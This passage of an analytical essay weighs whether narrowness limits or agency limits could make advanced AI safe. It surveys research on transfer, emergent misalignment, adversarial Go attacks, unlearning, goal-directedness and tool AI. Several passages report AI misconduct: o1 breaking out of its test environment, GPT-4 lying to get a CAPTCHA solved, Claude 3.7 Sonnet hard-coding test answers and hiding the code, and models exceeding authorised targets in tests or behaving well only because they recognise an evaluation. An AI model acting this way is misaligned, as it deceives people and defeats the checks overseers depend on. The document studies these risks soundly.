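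Someone who has to draw a line between general and narrow systems can accept LeCun's claim that human brains are specialised. Soares fears systems that master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and humans have learned all three. So a cap has to measure breadth against the tasks that matter in human affairs, because every possible system would be narrow if the word meant only "unable to do everything".

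Goldfeder and colleagues' call to "embrace specialization" is not an endorsement of a cap. They want AI that can learn to beat people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would judge it by how quickly it picks up new skills. Such a system would be about as general as anything Soares describes. They also suggest combining specialists into larger systems, and a hundred narrow programs working together behind one interface could be a general system. So it makes sense for a cap to count both what a whole system can do and what it can quickly learn, much as Aguirre defines generality in *Keep the Future Human* as broad scope and adaptability.

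### Seven hard cases

A system can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. The table separates the task developers set for the system, the data they trained it on, what it can do, and what people are allowed to use it for.

| System | Task | Training data | Abilities | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Not limited |
| AlphaFold 2 | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Not limited |
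| Weather model | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Not limited |
| Traditional theorem prover | Narrow | None | Narrow | Not limited |
| Model trained only on code | Narrow | One medium, many subjects | Probably broad | Up to the developer |
| AlphaProof | Narrow | Mathematics and code | Mostly narrow | Narrow |
| AlphaEvolve | Fairly broad | Very broad | Broad | Narrow |

Chess engines, AlphaFold 2 and typical AI weather models are narrow in every way that concerns the system itself. A chess engine chooses chess moves, and AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. A typical AI weather model learns from decades of records to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then repeats that step to forecast further ahead. Its training data is enormous, but all of it is about weather. Farmers, airlines and armies can all use the forecasts, so a system with narrow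 abilities can have broad uses.

A traditional theorem prover searches for formal proofs using rules that its programmers wrote, and it needs no training data. Its uses are broader than they seem, because engineers can turn questions about a processor or an encryption protocol into theorems. But the prover has no information about processors beyond what the engineers write down, so most of that breadth comes from the engineers.

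A model trained only on code probably isn't narrow. Programs deal with payrolls, orbits and hospital records, and programmers explain them in comments written in ordinary language. To predict the next line of a payroll program well, a model has to learn something about payrolls. It can also write programs, which can do a wide range of tasks.

Google DeepMind developed the last two products with the help of its general language model, Gemini. AlphaProof writes formal mathematical proofs that Lean can check, and can do little else. Its developers trained a language model on mathematics and code, then had it practise on a vast number of formal problems. They used a version of Gemini to translate many of those problems from ordinary language, which engineers do for a traditional prover. A strict ban on general models would have ruled out this way of making AlphaProof, even though the finished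 system is fairly narrow.

AlphaEvolve uses general models. Gemini models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the scaffolding feeds the best ones back for further changes. Google has used it to find faster ways of multiplying matrices and to schedule work in its data centres. The scaffolding accepts only code and keeps only what scores well, so the product looks specialised, but the Gemini models could also draft a contract or discuss a diagnosis with a different prompt. Similarly, if a shop's chatbot is a general model that has only been told to stick to refunds, the model could still do other tasks.

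Morris and colleagues argue for defining AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it to do so. By that standard, AlphaEvolve is a general system even though it is used for a narrow job.

### Four senses of "narrow"

People who call an AI system narrow may mean any of four things:

- **Narrow task:** its developers train and score it on one job or a few closely related ones.
- **Narrow training data:** it learns from only one kind of material.
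- **Narrow abilities:** it can do only a few kinds of thing, whatever anyone asks, and it cannot quickly learn others.
- **Narrow permitted use:** its instructions, its licence or the software around it let people use it for only a few purposes.

Narrowness of abilities is the sense that bears directly on the sharp left turn. Soares's scenario does not apply to a system that has no competence in fields such as bioengineering and cannot quickly acquire it, whatever its developers trained it on.

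Training on a narrow task or narrow data might keep an AI system's abilities narrow. A narrow task is not enough by itself, since base models gained broad abilities by learning only to predict text. AlphaZero's networks were trained on narrow data as well as a narrow task, and their abilities stayed narrow.

A limit on permitted use offers the least protection against a sharp left turn. It may stop a customer from misusing a product, but the underlying general model remains as capable as before. Soares also expects a general reasoner to find a way around this sort of restraint.

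Narrow abilities are the hardest of the four to verify. Developers can look up which task and data they used and inspect the software that limits what customers do, but they can discover abilities only by testing for them. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every task a sufficiently general system could do.

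## Whether narrow systems acquire general competence

A cap on generality works only if a system with a narrow job keeps narrow abilities as its developers improve it at that job. The precedents conflict. Language models became general although developers scored them only on predicting text, whereas Go programs improved from beginner level to far beyond any human without learning to do anything else. Whether a new system stays narrow seems to depend mostly on what it had learned before anyone tried to make it narrow.

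### How narrow training could produce broad ability

A hard task may reward skills that help with other tasks. Getting good at chess requires looking several moves ahead, and a system that learned to look ahead in general could use that skill to plan a delivery route or a war. Soares's argument relies on this mechanism, which could in principle work in any system whose task is hard enough.

A narrow system may also learn far more from its training data than its task requires, as base models did when they learned mathematics and law by predicting text. This can happen even with data from a single workplace, since a hospital's notes also mention patients' jobs, marriages and disputes with insurers.

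Finally, training on one task can change parts of a network that other tasks also use, which can improve or damage performance on those tasks. This matters only for a system that already has other abilities, such as a general model that a company fine-tunes for a single job.

### Training language models on games, mathematics and code

Several teams have trained a language model with reinforcement learning on one kind of task and then tested it on others. Some of the clearest gains came from games. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 100 games displayed as grids of text symbols. Its accuracy on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes algebra, geometry and graph puzzles, rose from 56.0 to 63.5 per cent. The same method raised accuracy to 62.3 per cent with 100 mathematics problems in place of the games, and to 59.0 per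 cent with 100 programming problems.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of training on games, because a game can generate endless new situations, while the other two models practised on the same 100 problems throughout. The game-trained model did no better than before on 183 contest mathematics problems. On 500 software repairs, its success rate fell from 9.6 per cent before the training to 7.2 per cent after it, though this could be chance.

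In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) took a model that reads both images and text and trained it on Snake and on a puzzle about how far an object has turned. Its average score on geometry benchmarks rose from 44.8 to 57.1, although it saw no equations or diagrams during this training. Training on Snake alone raised the score to 55.0 when the model reasoned about each move and was rewarded for good ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the same game data lowered the score to 32.1, and rewarding random moves produced almost no overall gain. The model seems to have benefited from practice at reasoning, and only when the feedback was correct.

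Some of that practice involved mathematics, because the prompts suggested ways to think, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple. Without these hints, the gain from Snake on a separate set of visual mathematics tests fell from 1.7 points to 0.3.

Logic puzzles had a similar effect in *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), where training on a suite of them improved a model's mathematics by 8.2 per cent on average, mostly on problems of medium difficulty. The training did not improve performance on simple arithmetic, which needs little reasoning, or on the hardest contest problems, which depend on specialised tricks.

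Studies disagree about how much training on mathematics helps in other domains. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained a model on one of six domains at a time and tested it on the rest. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. Mathematics was among the domains that transferred least. By contrast, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on mathematics helped in every other domain, by up to 25.9 points, and that training on database queries was the worst preparation for mathematics. The two studies used different sets of domains, which may account for much of the conflict.

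Training a model on one subject can also make it worse at others. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised a model's average puzzle score from 9 to 24 but made it worse at coding. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), the longer the largest models trained on mathematics, the worse they got at Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. *Gym-V* (2026) attributes the worst drops in performance in its experiments to default strategies that work in the training task but are wrong for the new one.

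A skill may not transfer even to harder versions of the same task. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a model the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another and asked it to find two inputs that produce a given output. The function might replace each digit with its remainder after division by five, so that 2 and 7 both become 2. After training on 18 functions, the model solved about 90 per cent of problems with six functions it had never seen. But its accuracy fell to 6 per cent on functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length.

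On familiar problems, the model worked backwards from the output 85 per cent of the time, but on the three hardest sets it did so less than half the time and mostly guessed whole strings, often until it ran out of space. Pang and Wang largely fixed this by mixing in functions that have only one possible input for each output. These problems were no harder and looked less like the test, but they rewarded working backwards.

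Broader training also helped in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where a model trained on all six domains beat every single-domain model in every domain. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model already learned in pretraining, and that little transfers where pretraining was thin. If so, training on Snake helped a model that had already seen a great deal of mathematics make better use of it. None of these experiments turned a narrow system into a general one.

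### Emergent misalignment

Training on one subject can change a model's behavior as well as its skills. In the best-known example, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave harmful answers, including advice to commit crimes, to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

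How often a model trained on insecure code gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team selected and 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. So the model was responding much more to what the training answers implied about their author than to the code itself.

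OpenAI researchers reproduced the result and found that it was not specific to code (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset caused broad misalignment, and more of it than the insecure code did. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect on a reasoning model, which sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

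These findings fit the idea that training on one task changes parts of a network that other tasks also use. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activity on unrelated questions in partly the same directions as on the training prompts.

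Nadaf's experiment is the most direct test, although it covers only one model, with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in the model's activity gave a small set of directions that represent who is speaking. The sets for four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than chance would produce, even before any training to misbehave. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad data, 27.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. Blocking those directions throughout training reduced this to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

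But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. In this model at least, the narrow behaviour and its side effects depended on the same mechanisms.

These persona features probably come from the broad text used in pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates the same kinds of feature in four other models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

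The effect is less universal than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random settings. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Given a sentence to complete about what it would do after a betrayal, one of them wrote "end the friendship" when trained on secure code and threatened to use a gun when trained on insecure code. The misalignment usually appeared late, after the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task, so stopping training early avoided most of it.

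Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in eight open models after training on each of 13 datasets. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relation between these results and model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein did. But the largest of the eight models had 70 billion parameters, so the study didn't test the range in which Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently. The model with almost no change may also have scored so low for a technical reason, since the fine-tuning method left most of one kind of layer untouched.

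Emergent misalignment doesn't make a model more capable. Two of the eight models lost about six points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Emergent misalignment matters for a cap on generality because a developer who trains a general model hard for one job still has a general model, and may have weakened its restraints.

### Programs trained from scratch on one domain

A Go program that learns by playing itself starts with random weights, and its only input is board positions. Go is hard enough to reward looking many moves ahead, so if a difficult task were enough to produce general reasoning, Go programs would be a good place to look for it. Attacks on these programs suggest that even their skill at Go is less general than their results imply.

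Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go systems. The programs won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by luring it into serious blunders rather than by playing well. In the best-known trick, the cyclic attack, the attacker gets its opponent to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without adjustment, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

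Retraining did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring trick. A person who understood why they lost the first ring would probably recognise the threat to the next one.

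The weakness is mildly reassuring about containment, since a Go program that cannot apply a lesson from one ring of stones to another is unlikely to apply it to biotechnology. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on narrow superhuman systems where opponents will look for weak points, as in computer security, because a system can be far better than people on average and still be unreliable.

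Evidence from inside narrow systems is consistent with their learning mainly about their own domain. Inside the CoinRun agent, for example, researchers found reward estimates tied to a wall in the game. A protein model probably has to learn some regularities of chemistry that nobody labelled for it, but its data consists of sequences and shapes and includes nothing about people, money or computers. If its developers added scientific papers so that biologists could question it in English, they would supply much of that missing information.

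### Removing abilities and keeping them out

Developers who want a broad model without particular abilities can try to leave those abilities out or remove them. The four available procedures differ in how easily further training can restore an ability.

**Filtering the pretraining data** means running a classifier over the text, deleting documents about the unwanted subject, and training a new model on what remains. A model that never learned virology has no hidden knowledge that a little fine-tuning could recover, so someone would have to teach it the subject from the beginning. The survey's finding that reinforcement learning achieves little where pretraining was thin suggests that this would be slow. But correcting each filtering mistake takes another pretraining run, and a user can still paste a textbook into the prompt. Some subjects are also hard to cut out. A developer would have to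 delete a good deal of fiction to remove the villains that Vetter and colleagues found, and a filter that removed all knowledge of people could leave a system unable to tell what they would object to.

Filtering training data removes particular subjects but doesn't make a model narrow. A model without virology is still a general system if it can reason about chemistry, code and law.

In **unlearning**, the developer takes a finished model and either trains it to fail on the unwanted subject while keeping its other answers the same, or edits the weights that seem responsible. It is hard to tell whether the ability is gone or only hidden. Nadaf tried three such edits on a misaligned model, and the misalignment survived all of them. In one case, about 97 per cent of the structure that carried it re-formed inside the part of the network's activity that the edit had cleared. This experiment targeted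 a disposition, and factual knowledge might be easier to remove, but other work on dispositions has found similar problems. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a method that cut emergent misalignment from about 20 to 3 per cent in one model by altering the training data, though targeted prompts could then bring much of it back.

Small amounts of training can also have large effects. Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned to write insecure code and restored its good behaviour by training it on only 200 harmless examples. That helps developers repair a model, but undoing a safeguard might take just as little effort.

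**Distillation** trains a fresh model, the student, on the outputs of the edited model, the teacher. Knowledge that the teacher still has but never displays should mostly fail to reach the student, because the student copies the teacher's outputs and not its weights. Distillation takes another training run and loses some quality. The student may also inherit unintended traits. Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that misalignment can pass through distillation, which is a particular concern when student and teacher began as the same base model. A student that really lacks an ability should be about as hard to train in it as a model that never had it, but only tests that include deliberate retraining can show that the ability is missing.

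**Confining knowledge to a removable part** of the network requires a decision before training starts. When a training document covers the unwanted subject, the training procedure updates only a chosen part of the network, which the developer later deletes. A company could keep the full version for approved biologists and release the reduced one to everyone else. The method depends on the knowledge staying in the chosen part, and one of Nadaf's results is discouraging. Blocking the persona directions in the model's activity had stopped misalignment completely, but preventing the weight updates from pointing along the same directions hardly changed its rate (26.6 per cent against 26.7). Controlling where training makes changes may therefore not control what the model learns. If the separation does hold, an attacker who has only the reduced version should have to teach it the subject again,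 much as with filtering.

### Which systems stay narrow

The third premise of the case for a cap is that limited systems stay limited. The premise is most secure for systems trained from scratch on data from a single domain, such as chess engines, Go programs and protein models. These systems can be fragile or have the wrong goals, but the evidence gives little reason to expect them to become general as they get better at their tasks. Connecting one to a language model creates a broader system that needs its own assessment.

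A general model that its developers have specialised by fine-tuning still has its broad abilities, and ordinary further training can draw them out or change how the model uses them. Results on unlearning suggest that suppressing an ability afterwards is weak protection against anyone who can retrain the model, including anyone who can download its weights.

Models trained from scratch on a broad medium, such as all public code or all mathematical writing, are harder to classify as narrow or general. Their data describes much of the world indirectly, so it would be unwise to assume they are narrow before testing them on unrelated tasks, both with and without further training. This problem will arise with many useful specialist systems, because building on a language model, as AlphaProof's developers did, saves a lot of work.

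## What agency is and whether high ability requires it

If developers cannot keep a useful system narrow, they could still limit its agency. That helps only if a system can be highly capable without being very agentic. Researchers disagree about whether that is possible, and partly about what agency means.

### Affordances, goals and intelligence

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview of LawZero's work, divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred one. *Intelligence* is the ability to learn, remember and reason efficiently. Each comes in degrees,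 and a system is agentic to the extent that it has all three.

A chess engine has a goal in this sense because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, has none if its training only rewards accurate probabilities. It gains a preference if its developers give one category double weight. A base model has no goals in this sense either, but developers can easily add them through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or scaffolding.

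LawZero wants to raise intelligence while keeping the other two low. An earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), claims that a system needs all three to pose the dangers the paper describes. Fornasiere and colleagues make the more cautious claim that removing any one of them greatly reduces the risk.

Either way, the plan requires AI systems to become more intelligent without becoming more goal-directed. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats intelligence and agency as separate and does not count intelligence as part of agency. But one of its dimensions of agency is *goal persistence*, which means continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles by trying new strategies. A system seems to need a good deal of this persistence to do difficult work over a long period.

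### Detecting a goal by predicting behaviour

Agency can be defined by how a system behaves, without asking what goes on inside it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may ascribe goals to a thing when doing so helps them predict it. Under this definition, a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has that goal.

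They illustrate this with a mouse that has cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability. Suppose the mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. One observer merely guesses, giving each direction a probability of 0.5. Another assumes that the mouse is after the cheese and can choose how competent a cheese-seeker to expect. The best choice is one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Each observer's score is the average logarithm of the probability they gave to what the mouse actually did, so a perfect forecaster scores zero and everyone else scores below it:

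- Guessing: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- Assuming the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. A mouse that always turns left scores zero, because assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict what it does. The CoinRun agent behaved much like this second mouse, running right wherever the coin was.

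The measure has some odd consequences. A mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse separated from the cheese by glass scores zero, because under this measure a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. Under LawZero's definition, that mouse would lack an affordance but still have the goal, so the two definitions can give different results for the same mouse.

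*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that anyone can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. Someone could say, for example, that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Checking whether an assumed goal predicts behaviour better than guesswork rules out some silly cases, but someone still has to choose which goals to test and where the system ends and its surroundings begin. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that behaviour can also mislead, because a capable system with the wrong aims may act helpfully to serve them.

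### Whether language models use the ability they have

MacDermott and colleagues tested their method only on small problems. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took a different approach to language models, asking how much of its ability a model devotes to a goal that someone gives it:

(actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

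In one task the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was noisy. The researchers first tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height as a separate task, then simulated the towers it would build if it were equally accurate in the full task. If, hypothetically, random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulation predicted 18 and the model's towers averaged 17, its goal-directedness would be two thirds, because it achieved two of the three centimetres of predicted improvement.

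They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, though it wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building what it was told to build, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan what to build. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap between its performance and its ability.

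The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait and separate from skill. This is somewhat encouraging for LawZero. But the tasks were small, with at most five blocks, and the researchers considered only goals given in the prompt, not any the models had picked up in training. The models also had the skills the tasks required but did them badly because they didn't persist, so a company that wants its models to do longer jobs will train them to persist.

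### Soares's case that ability brings wanting

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) responds to people who thought that the mildness of language models had refuted the worry about agents. It argues that the models seemed to want little for the same reason that they couldn't yet run a large engineering project. Soares defines wanting by behaviour, regardless of what a system feels: a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. For example, people don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might say so of one that spat out oranges, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in.

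A long task in the real world runs into surprises. A system that switched to a new target after each surprise would never finish, so one that finishes reliably must notice obstacles, get around them and return to the same target. Soares considers this nearly a tautology. A chess program's ability to win whatever its opponent does is the same as its ability to steer the board to checkmate.

He then repeats, with less argument, his earlier point that the system's target may not be the one its developers trained it on. If both claims are right, a developer may end up with a system that is excellent at removing obstacles, has the wrong aim, and treats a person trying to switch it off as another obstacle.

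The first claim is hard to deny but doesn't establish much danger by itself. A reviewer of the post accepted it but pointed out that a system might want to finish a project and want even more to act with integrity, as many people do. Other readers doubted how far the claim extends. They argued that designing a machine can take years without new obstacles arising in the world while the designer thinks, and that a person could supply the persistence by asking a model for the next step after every setback. One defender of Soares agreed that a system which wants only what its prompt asks for would be very safe, but said that it would still count as wanting. Defining wanting this broadly preserves the correlation but removes most of the reason to fear it.

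In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI systems become more driven as training makes them more effective, and give examples. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have a vision impairment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by inserting the expected answers, and users reported that it hid the code that did this.

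Claude's cheating is the most telling of these, because users plainly wanted the opposite. It shows a model pursuing a result its instructions didn't endorse. But it was the sort of result that training rewards, and the model pursued it within a single task. That is still some way from a lasting aim that carries over from one task to the next.

### How long a task models can complete

If Soares is right, wanting should grow as AI systems become able to handle longer tasks. The usual measure of that ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, so the horizon measures difficulty rather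 than how long a model can work unattended.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as about 5 hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, as about 12. The second estimate was rough, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly exhausted the available tasks. METR published results from a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

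The trend is more robust than any single time horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation, while errors in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The tasks that models can complete are much shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 and 9 minutes. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software jobs with clear, automatic checks, whereas office work often involves missing context and changing requirements.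 METR also asked models to design evaluations for its own researchers, who found none of the results useful.

This matters for Soares's argument because his long tasks are messy. A model that recovers from the setbacks in a week-long programming task is persistent in his sense, but that is much weaker evidence about whether it would hold to a target for months in a world that keeps changing.

### A spectrum of training methods

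The main reply to Soares is that a system's tendency to steer depends on what its training selected for. In an online discussion of the 2025 Scientist AI paper, a defender of the approach argued that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it rewards outcomes, when those outcomes are further in the future, when the system gets quicker feedback from the world, and when more of the world lies between its outputs and the reward.

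At one extreme, a system might take several actions a second for years, with a company's share price as its reward. If it became good at this, it would almost certainly be a powerful agent. Today's reinforcement learning for language models is much less extreme. It rewards outcomes, such as a program that runs, but over short episodes with little interaction with the outside world. At the other extreme, training scores only the output itself, for example by the probability a model gave to the next word, so it doesn't favour outputs for their effects.

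A critic began the exchange by objecting that the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and everything else. A program trained to classify chess moves by quality, the critic pointed out, becomes a chess player as soon as someone relabels its classifications as moves. The defender's best answer was that an agent changes its outputs to get the same result when people try to prevent it, whereas an oracle's answers depend on what is true, whatever people do with them. The chess example fits this answer poorly, though, because a move's quality is already a judgement about who will win.

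Another participant argued that because agency is useful, a method that discourages it may need far more computation to reach the same ability, and the extra computation might bring some agency back. The spectrum leaves this out. A method has to curb agency at the level of ability people want, and nobody in the discussion knew how to calculate the net effect.

A system trained only on its outputs could also become an agent by accident. Bengio argues in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that this is unlikely because agents make up an exponentially small share of possible predictors. But training selects predictors that score well rather than picking them at random, and human text may reward a model for learning how agents think, because people wrote it for their own purposes. LawZero accepts part of this worry and warns in its press release *An AI that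 Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that imitating people or seeking their approval can produce "implicit agency", meaning goal-seeking that nobody asked for.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

In the comments on Soares's post, one critic predicted that AI systems would soon write novels as good as published ones while remaining as tool-like as GPT-4. A defender answered that nobody understood the difference between tools and agents well enough to judge such a prediction. Measures like those of Everitt and MacDermott make that answer less convincing than it was in 2023, though neither group has applied its measure to the agents of late 2026.

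Those agents can't settle the matter on their own. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on checkable results, and both sides would expect such training to produce systems that steer around obstacles. Correlations between models don't help much either. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. Soares would expect that correlation, but newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, and adapting to a change is different from holding on to a goal.

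A better experiment would train two versions of one base model. Developers would reward one for finished results and the other only for the quality of each output, regardless of what happened next. They would bring both to the same time horizon, record how much computation each needed, and then put new obstacles in their way. If Soares is right, the second version will either fall short on long tasks or be just as persistent. If the reply is right, it can match the first on ability and still show much less steering. Testers would have to run both versions with and without scaffolding, since a loop that keeps asking for the next step could itself produce the persistence.

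They would also need to see what each version does when the obstacle is a limit set by people. Some evidence already counts against the gloomiest reading of Soares. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could succeed by going beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

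So greater ability does not always make a model more willing to treat human limits as obstacles, at least over the range OpenAI tested. Astra may still want things in Soares's sense, since it keeps working towards the goals people set it. However, OpenAI lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, among the limits on its findings. A model that recognised the test might have stayed within bounds for that reason alone.

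## Tool AI and oracles: asking for plans instead of actions

Developers decide what a capable AI system is connected to, even if nobody can tell whether it steers towards goals of its own. They could build a tool AI, which works out options and displays them while a person takes every action. This limits the system's affordances and autonomy but not its intelligence.

### Karnofsky's proposal

The best-known version of the idea comes from Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, who was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, was explaining why it would not recommend the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute hoped to work out a goal that a superintelligent agent could safely pursue. Karnofsky thought that switching on such an agent would end in disaster more than 90 per cent of the time,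 even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked its goal. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and learn from the results.

He suggested building a tool instead. An agent and a tool both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool displays a summary of the calculation, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions scored well.

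Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by things like distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. He says nearly all modern software separates calculating a result from acting on it, so programmers can choose to display the result.

He also thought the program would have no incentive to deceive users when displaying its results. It would maximise P only within a calculation and then follow an instruction to describe that calculation, with no instruction to bring P about. It might still misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some and explain why.

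This argument depends on the two steps being separate, and Karnofsky accepted that they might not be in some routes to general AI, such as copying a human brain without understanding it. Large language models are closer to that case than to Google Maps. The same network produces both the plan and its description, and developers train it partly on people's ratings of that description. A summary that pleases people can therefore earn more reward than a candid one.

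### Yudkowsky's reply: the search and the check

Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that most of the difficulty is in the calculation step. A planner can't score every possible plan, so it needs clever ways of finding good ones. Researchers took about 30 years to produce a program that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, even though the effect of each move is known exactly. A planner that could outdo them would have to do original research and write its own programs. If it could do the same for medicine, it would contain a very powerful problem solver, whether it displayed its plans or carried them out.

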